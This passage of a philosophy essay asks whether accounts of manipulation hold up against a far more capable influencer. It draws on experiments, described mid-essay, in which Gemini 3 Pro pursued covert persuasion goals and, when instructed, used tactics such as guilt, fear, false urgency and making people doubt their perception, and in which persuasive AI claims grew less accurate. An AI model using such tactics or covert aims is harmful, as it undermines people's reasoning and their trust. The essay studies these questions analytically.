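The narrower reading seems to hold up better. Suppose Ana gives the last of four sentences 40 percent of her attention, although it deserves only 25 percent. She has this defect no matter who writes to her, so we can ask whether a message would have worked as well on someone just like her without it. A message giving the time of the last train would have, since a more careful Ana would catch the same train. The message that ends with her father's health might not. However able the influencer is, it can still say things that would work on the more careful Ana, so the account doesn't count everything it says as manipulation.

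But the account depends on what counts as a defect. Rinofner-Kreidl (2015), in *Epistemic Authority and Manipulation*, observes that manipulation benefits from the "limited range and imperfect nature of human reasoning", and from its entanglement with moods and desires. If we compared Ana with a flawless reasoner, all her limits would be defects, and even honest influence could work through them. A teacher who leaves a difficult lemma out of a proof convinces her pupil partly because he misses a gap that a flawless pupil would notice. An influencer far abler than Ana would have to simplify almost everything it told her, so almost all of it would work partly through her defects, and the account would collapse after all.

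We could instead compare Ana with ordinary people. Losing track of a 200-step argument would then not be a defect, because everyone would lose track. But nearly everyone is also prone to anchoring, so a salesman who starts with an absurdly high price would not be exploiting a defect either, even though anchoring is the sort of bias that many writers on manipulation have in mind.

A better answer is that a limit counts as a defect only where it leads Ana away from what her reasons support. The teacher uses her pupil's limits to get him to accept a true theorem for roughly the right reasons, while the salesman uses the buyer's to get him to overpay. This test gives sensible verdicts at any level of ability, but it depends on whether the influence produces a mistake, which is already the test in trickery accounts. The vulnerability account would add only that the target was already prone to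 the mistake and the influencer took advantage of that. Noggle's later view, that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, has the same structure.

The narrower reading also leaves out cases in which the target responds reasonably. Trusting a competent doctor isn't a defect, so a doctor who lies to his patient doesn't exploit a defect, which is a good reason for Rudinow to list deception separately. The camping trip is harder to fit in, because the parent's wish not to disappoint the children isn't a defect either, and the parent's partner told no lies. The broader reading includes the camping trip only because it includes everything.

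Rinofner-Kreidl describes manipulation as an asymmetry of knowledge: the manipulator knows what he is after and how he is trying to get it, and he keeps this from the target. This differs from the inequality that worries defenders of the parity argument, because it doesn't require much general ability. A five-year-old who fakes a stomach ache to stay off school knows something her father doesn't, even if he is a famous paediatrician.

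### Pressure

In Rudinow's example, the manager has to know her employee. Accounts that count pressure itself as manipulative require less of the influencer. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, the doctor only needs a patient who minds upsetting her. Joel Feinberg places ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He draws the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion, so on his view some manipulation may count as force.

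Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's account again includes some of the influencer's psychology. On their account, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influencer becomes manipulative when he no longer mainly aims to convince the target in good faith that the act makes sense by her own lights, and instead deliberately puts pressure on what he "presumes to be the manipulable features" of her motivation. Like Rudinow's "supposed", "presumes" refers to the influencer's beliefs. An able influencer will presume correctly more often, but a clumsy one who presumes wrongly also meets the condition.

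Cognitive ability matters less to pressure than to trickery because pressure requires the influencer to be able to do something the target would mind. Suppose Tonya's plan is worth 10 to her, and she will drop it if Irving threatens something she would mind more. He could be short with her for a day (which she would mind at 3), sulk for a week (6), or end the friendship (12). He succeeds one time in three if he picks a threat at random, and every time if he knows how much she would mind each one. But a stranger whose displeasure she would mind at 1 will always fail, even if he understands her far better than Irving does. Insight helps an influencer choose among the threats he can make, but doesn't give him new ones. An influencer who uses arguments isn't limited in this way, since more ability gives him more arguments.

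A cost also can't influence the target unless she understands it, so an influencer gains little from subtlety. If a brilliant doctor and a dull one each tell a patient that they will be upset, and he would mind upsetting either of them equally, both put him under the same pressure. The account also passes the high-ability test. An influencer that tells Ana how long the contract runs doesn't impose the three years on her. When Irving truthfully warns Tonya that her friends will think less of her, the cost comes from her friends, and he only reports it. If he had persuaded the friends to disapprove, he would be applying pressure.

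Ability can still affect pressure at an earlier stage. An influencer that had spent a year becoming the one Ana confides in could threaten to withdraw that relationship, and it might have needed great skill to gain her trust. It could also bluff by threatening consequences that it couldn't or didn't intend to impose. We should ask how it won her affection in the first case and whether it deceived her in the second, but these questions are separate from the question of pressure.

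### Whether manipulative tactics work

Susser and his colleagues agree with Rudinow that knowing people's weaknesses would make a manipulator more effective. Experiments with language models now offer some evidence about the ways capable persuaders succeed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, investment or health supplements, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In one version the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent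 misinformation. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a promised bonus.

The researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model counted them, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it didn't.

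On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the version of the model instructed to manipulate and the version without such instructions, although the first used tactics such as playing on guilt and fear more than three times as often. If these tactics were the main source of the model's influence, it should have changed many more minds. Both versions were better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition. The results in the other fields were less uniform. The version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views about investments and reversing views about supplements, but it had no significant advantage in reversing views about investments or getting people to stake their bonus on them. For supplements, the version without such instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening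 people's existing views.

People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, much as Irving tried giving reasons before he thought of sulking. Assigning the tactics at random would help to separate these explanations.

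Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views about policy and health, but more likely to sign, donate or otherwise commit themselves. A tactic that works in Britain and America may therefore not exploit a weakness all humans share. The results also suggest that what changes someone's mind may differ from what gets them to act.

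### Information and accuracy

Other experiments suggest that able persuaders succeed largely by supplying information. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported large experiments on political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise them, an AI model's persuasiveness came mainly from how rich its replies were in facts, rather than from its size or how well it tailored its messages to each person. A study by Lin and colleagues in the US, Canada and Poland also found that AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

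The newest comparison with human experts, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), used this approach. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included a representative sample of 132 crowd workers, more persuasive people with large cash incentives and time to prepare, and elite debaters coached with feedback on their own results. The AI was instructed to persuade by providing information and was still more persuasive than the experts.

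These findings count against the idea that ability helps an influencer mainly by revealing each person's weak spots. If it did, tailoring should have mattered more. However, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The experiments also involve strangers talking briefly about questions that someone else chose. They are much weaker evidence about what a system could do with years of someone's messages, or about relationships such as companionship and romance, which Akbulut and colleagues mention as contexts still to study.

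Persuading people with facts is reassuring only if the facts are true. Hackenburg and his colleagues also checked their systems' claims and found that the methods that made the systems more persuasive tended to make the claims less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. A system that makes as many claims as it can may make more mistakes, and people may be responding to the amount of apparent evidence without much regard to whether it is true.

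Making more claims can cause problems even if accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a human persuader makes 5 claims to Ana and an AI makes 25, and that one claim in five is false in each case. Ana is equally careful in both conversations and checks three claims at random, which is all she has time for. On average, she will leave 0.4 false claims unchecked after talking to the human and 4.4 after talking to the AI.

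Whether the AI exploited a vulnerability depends on which reading of vulnerability we adopt. On the narrower reading it didn't, because having time to check only three claims isn't a defect in how Ana responds to reasons. On the broader reading it did if it relied on her lack of time, which, like her limited memory for long arguments, is a vulnerability that only a fast and fluent influencer can use. On a trickery account, neither reading would matter, only whether the AI knew that some of its claims were false.

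### Counting manipulation

Measuring how much people change doesn't show how an influencer changed them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book, and 20 percent would have picked a sponsored one by chance. Depending on how the researchers promoted the books, the actual share ranged from 22.4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, to 61.1 percent. Someone who picks a sponsored novel may have no false beliefs about it and may enjoy it, so the 61.1 percent could include people the system tricked, people it flattered, and people it introduced to a book that suited them.

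Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed views "persuasive efficacy" because both ordinary persuasion and manipulation could have contributed to it. To count manipulation itself, they defined it as circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They used the eight tactics as a proxy for manipulation in this sense.

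The count would differ under other accounts. When the model had a goal but no instructions to manipulate, 8.8 percent of its replies on policy contained one of the tactics. But the researchers had chosen which side it would argue for, and it would presumably have argued just as hard for the other side if they had asked. If so, it failed to track reasons, and Gorin could plausibly count nearly every reply as manipulation. Nearly every reply would also count on the broader reading of vulnerability, if the model could predict how people would respond. On the narrower reading, even some of the 8.8 percent might not count, because an appeal to fear exploits no defect if the fear is proportionate.

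## Views without a strict definition

When one account counts nearly every reply in an experiment as manipulation and another counts hardly any, the word may not stand for a single thing. Felicia Ackerman reached roughly this conclusion in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought the term has "combinatorial vagueness". We connect it with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

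Of the features on Ackerman's list, shrewdness is the closest to cognitive ability. A shrewd remark is, to that extent, more like manipulation than the same remark from someone who doesn't know what he is doing. Ackerman's view is therefore ability-dependent. But it doesn't collapse, because shrewdness isn't enough for manipulation, and a very shrewd adviser can advise people without manipulating them.

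Cohen (2025) develops the idea into a full theory in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He motivates it with counterexamples to existing definitions. In one, Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with option A or option D, but an acquaintance who would profit from D wants her to end up with it. The acquaintance gives Gabby good reasons to choose B, waits until she is used to it, then persuades her to move to C and finally to D. Gabby never notices the plan, but she reasons properly at each step and ends up with something she was content with all along. Cohen thinks the acquaintance has manipulated her without leading her astray. In another case, a passer-by asks Smith, a grumpy man, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows it does but can't face a conversation, so he says he has no clue. He has deliberately caused a false belief, yet Cohen doesn't think he has manipulated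 the passer-by, since Smith gave no thought to the passer-by's mind and had no use for him.

If Cohen is right about both cases, producing a faulty mental state is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Gorin can still explain why Gabby's acquaintance is a manipulator, since the acquaintance would have argued for D whatever Gabby had reason to do. Cohen objects to Gorin with the case of David, who hopes to meet a friend of Dina's and knows the friend will come to a party if Dina does. Dina asks David whether she should go, and he tells her, truthfully, that she would meet people useful to her career. His ulterior motive hardly seems to matter. But if Dina is attracted to David and he offers the same good advice unasked, he seems manipulative. Gorin's definition gives us no reason to think it matters who started the conversation, so Cohen concludes that we need some grasp of manipulation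 before we can apply the definition. David is equally clever in both versions, so the same advice can be manipulative in one case and not in another for reasons unrelated to the speaker's ability.

### Operating a person

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that persuasion and other kinds of influence are usually too mixed together for us to identify manipulation by looking for the part that isn't argument. In his account, the details of an influence can change gradually until we start to perceive it as manipulation. At that point we perceive a metaphor he calls "mechanification," in which the influencer seems to be operating the other person like a machine.

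How apt the metaphor is depends on a cluster of features. Cohen lists ten. Two concern the influencer's intention, namely its kind (whether he means to work the target like a mechanism) and its intensity. The others are:

- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting her rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on her, especially if it is unwanted
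- acting for the influencer's own sake
- making her a pawn in a grand plan
- influencing her in a way that the situation gives her little reason to expect

None of these features is necessary, but the more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. There is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

Some features of manipulation have little to do with cognitive ability. An influencer with little ability can intend to control someone like a mechanism, strongly want to do so, and act entirely for their own benefit. Ability makes other features easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee them. A perceptive influencer can find more vulnerabilities to exploit and more ways around someone's judgement, but can also choose not to use them.

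Cohen says manipulation needs at least enough sophistication to see how to harness another person's mind, which Smith's lie lacked. Plans with several steps require more ability. Suppose Gabby would choose D half the time if left alone, and would go back to A for good if she balked at any of the three steps. If each step works 70 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 34 percent of the time, and the acquaintance would do better to say nothing. The plan is worth trying only if each step works at least about 80 percent of the time. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the plan works 97 percent of the time. Ordinary people mostly can't manipulate each other through long chains of steps, but a very able influencer could.

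Transparency and expectation are less clear. Transparency falls as the influencer's ability rises if it means being easy to see through, but not if it only means concealing nothing. People also don't currently expect a few sentences about a job to have such a carefully calculated effect on them. If everyone came to assume that AI systems shape each sentence for its effect, the influence would match their expectations and so count as less manipulative on this feature, which seems wrong if people have simply resigned themselves to it.

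### Scoring Ana's senders

Lars, Clare and Paul all send Ana the ordering that ends with her father. Two features are the same for all three because they depend only on the words and on Ana: how far the message upsets her judgement, and what it does to her life. Paul scores highest on most of the others. He chose the ordering to produce her decision, for his own benefit, using her habit of dwelling on the last sentence, and he would rather she didn't know. Lars scores close to nothing on these because he drew lots. Clare scores a little for insight into Ana's mind, since she had to work out what would confuse Ana.

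Senders who differ only in how well they predict Ana's answer are harder to separate. The one who is right 99 times in 100 understands her better than the one who is right 55 times, and can rely on her habits in a way the other can't. So Cohen's theory is ability-dependent, but only by degrees. The same message moves some way along the scale as the sender's predictions improve, but it doesn't necessarily go from innocent to manipulative.

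We can make the high-ability test more concrete by scoring each of the ten features from 0 to 1 and adding the scores. Cohen gives no such formula, and in practice the features would interact. Suppose, pessimistically, that great ability raises getting into the target's head, lack of transparency and unexpectedness to 1 whatever the influencer does. An ordinary person's remarks could then score from 0 to 10, and a very able influencer's from 3 to 10. The able influencer's most considerate advice would look slightly manipulative, but it would still score far below a deliberate trap.

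The theory would face a more serious problem if those three features mattered much more than the rest. If they carried 80 percent of the weight, everything the influencer said would score at least 8 out of 10. A defender of the parity argument could claim that they do matter this much, and could appeal to the metaphor of operating Ana. A machine does the same thing whenever someone presses the same button, so the more reliably Ana responds, the better the metaphor seems to fit.

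But the metaphor involves more than reliability. A pedestrian crossing at a red light is almost certain that the waiting drivers will stay where they are, yet nobody sees her as operating them. An operator presses a button to make the machine do something, and doesn't care whether the machine has been given a good reason to do it. Paul treats Ana this way, but Clare doesn't. On this reading, a very able influencer can score low, provided it uses its insight to make itself clear and leaves the decision to the person it is influencing.

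Cohen also holds that perception decides which combinations of features amount to manipulation, which raises the question of whose perception counts. It can't be the target's, because Gabby never notices anything. It would have to be the perception of an observer who knows what the influencer did and why, as Cohen's readers do. Such an observer may be hard to find when the influencer is very able. She may also misperceive the case, because she learned the concept of manipulation from people in whom the features tend to go together. For example, people who understand us uncannily well usually want something, so she might find Clare's insight sinister and miss what Paul is doing because he shows no sign of wanting anything.

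### If manipulation isn't typically bad

Cohen claims that manipulation "is … not even typically bad", and that it seems bad only because the extreme examples are bad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily. People do this constantly, and he thinks social life couldn't function without it. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, he argues that some manipulation would survive even in a realistic political utopia, for instance in mobilising people and negotiating. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he adds that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case, so manipulation as such doesn't count against an act.

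If he is right, half of the parity argument's conclusion is no longer troubling. Even if everything a very able influencer says to Ana is manipulation to some extent, saying so would be no more an accusation than saying that her friends influence her. We would still want to know which of its manipulations were bad, and we would have to use the ten features again to find out.

Cohen's reassurance may also depend on both sides having roughly equal ability to manipulate each other. In most of his everyday examples, the manipulation runs both ways, as between parents and children, doctors and patients, employers and workers, and coaches and athletes. When each side can do it, nobody gets their way all the time, and small manipulations may well make life easier for everyone. But Ana couldn't charm or outwit an influencer far more capable than she is. It might smooth over every awkward moment between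 them in the way that suited it, and she couldn't do the same. Its manipulations might not be bad, but we can't infer that they would be harmless from the fact that ours mostly are.

### Influencing people too much

Marcia Baron's 2003 paper on manipulativeness focuses on the manipulator's character rather than the act. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in Aristotle's sense. People can go wrong in how much they influence others, and also in how, when, whom and for what ends. Someone at the opposite extreme doesn't offer helpful advice, or lets a drunk friend drive home.

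This gives a very able influencer two ways to fail. It foresees more of Ana's mistakes than a neighbour would, so it has more chances both to say something useful and to interfere. Silence won't always be the virtuous choice. The idea of a vice doesn't imply that an able influencer must have one, so Baron's view passes the high-ability test, provided there is a right amount of influence for such an influencer to aim at.

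Ability may still make the vice more tempting. Suppose a neighbour would need twenty minutes to explain the pension rules to Ana and, being clumsy, about as long to trick her into signing up. A far abler influencer could trick her in ten seconds but couldn't explain the rules that quickly, because Ana would still have to read and think at her own pace. Baron says that manipulativeness sometimes reflects "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational", and this nuisance would seem much larger to the abler influencer.

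Noggle objects that excess doesn't distinguish manipulation from other ways of overdoing influence, such as coercion, or continuing to offer sound arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has asked you to stop. Baron's remark about impatience suggests the reply that manipulators fail to treat the other person as rational. The persistent arguer does treat her as rational, to a fault, and so in a way does the robber, who relies on his victim to see the sense in handing over the money. This reply distinguishes manipulation from both, but it does so by the failure to treat someone as rational, so the excess explains little. We would also need to explain what it means to treat Ana as rational when we already know what she will conclude. The example of the long-division teacher suggests that it can't require being in doubt about the answer.

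### The terms of a relationship

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, and these terms vary. A chess player may set a trap for his opponent that he couldn't decently set for his business partner. If Ana's message comes from a recruiter for a rival firm, she should expect him to order the facts to his advantage, but she could reasonably resent her sister for doing the same.

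How equal the parties are can affect the terms. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women in societies that don't let them pursue their ends openly, and that one argument for it is that people in subordinate positions can do so little. By the same reasoning, we might allow the stronger party less, because it has other options. The account would then depend on ability, and in a sensible direction, since a child's fake tears would violate the terms less than her mother's.

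The parity argument could apply here too. Terms develop between people who deal with each other over time and can object when someone breaks them. Ana and a far more capable influencer may have no settled terms for it to violate. Worse, it could propose terms that suit it and persuade her to accept them.

The best reply is that the weaker party's agreement has never been the only source of terms. Doctors, guardians and trustees deal with people who often can't judge their work, so others have set the duties of these roles. Someone could also set terms for an influencer more capable than any doctor. But we would then judge those terms by whether they were fair to Ana, and Greenspan's idea doesn't include an account of fairness between such unequal parties. A patient's terms with her doctor also depend on other doctors being able to tell when he has broken them.

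### Other rights

Sophie Gibert's view lets us do almost entirely without the concept of manipulation. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences someone's practical reasoning in a way that infringes one of their other rights against interference. Merely giving people further reasons doesn't count as this kind of influence. Jared Parmer discusses the cases she relies on in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts her opponent about playing safe until he tries something rash. Gibert thinks the saleswoman and the player both make the other person reason worse without wronging them.

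She could fully accept the parity argument. Even if "manipulation" no longer distinguished any particular kind of influence once the influencer was able enough, an influencer that falsely told Ana her father was ill would still infringe her right not to be misled. We could say so without using the word "manipulation".

Parmer objects that on this view the complaint "you manipulated me" is never justified. People often make this complaint, so Gibert needs to explain why they are mistaken. He also thinks she picks rights to suit the case. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer replies that Gibert assumes this right without a general theory of rights against interference, and that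 such a theory would somehow have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

Cohen's Smith example gives Gibert a partial answer. If Smith wrongs the passer-by without manipulating him, we have a reason, independent of any view about manipulation, to recognise a right not to be misled. The missing theory is a bigger problem when the influencer is very able. If Ana had a right not to have her reasoning predictably steered, almost anything the influencer said might infringe it. If she has only the familiar rights, the influencer could do to her all day what the saleswoman does once, without infringing any of them. A customer who overpays for a tie by 2 dollars has little to complain about, but at 1,000 purchases a year the same trick costs him 2,000 dollars. Gibert could say that harm on this scale infringes some further right, but she would have to say which.

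### A definition good enough for the law

Some writers do without a strict definition of manipulation but don't think that one is impossible. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should find the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover every case, and he doesn't claim that the two accounts he offers are exhaustive. He still proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the kinds that governments should regulate.

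This seems right for the cases he starts from. For example, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and adds $90 in fees. Lawmakers can ban this without a theory of manipulation, and the ban applies equally to a hotel owner who copied the trick from a competitor and to a system that worked out which guests wouldn't notice. Differences in ability don't make it harder to see that the room costs $290 instead of the advertised $200.

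Sunstein's reasons for the right not to be manipulated depend more on how much the influencer knows. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues on Kantian grounds that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. It also argues on welfare grounds that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who probably lack critical information. This second argument assumes that the target knows at least about as much as the influencer. An influencer that knew more than Ana about how each job would turn out for her would undermine it, and the case for protecting her would then rest mainly on her dignity and agency.

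A broader legal standard also has a practical weakness. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a working definition: influence that doesn't respect someone's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Suppose a court could apply this definition confidently to 95 of every 100 ways of putting a message, but found the other 5 unclear. If most people choose their words without thinking about the law, only about 5 percent of their messages will be unclear cases, so an approximate definition works well. An influencer that could predict the court as well as it predicts Ana could choose from those 5 every time. Unclear cases would then no longer be rare, even though the definition was no vaguer. Specific bans, like the one on hidden fees, don't have this weakness, but they leave an able influencer free to use any method they don't list.
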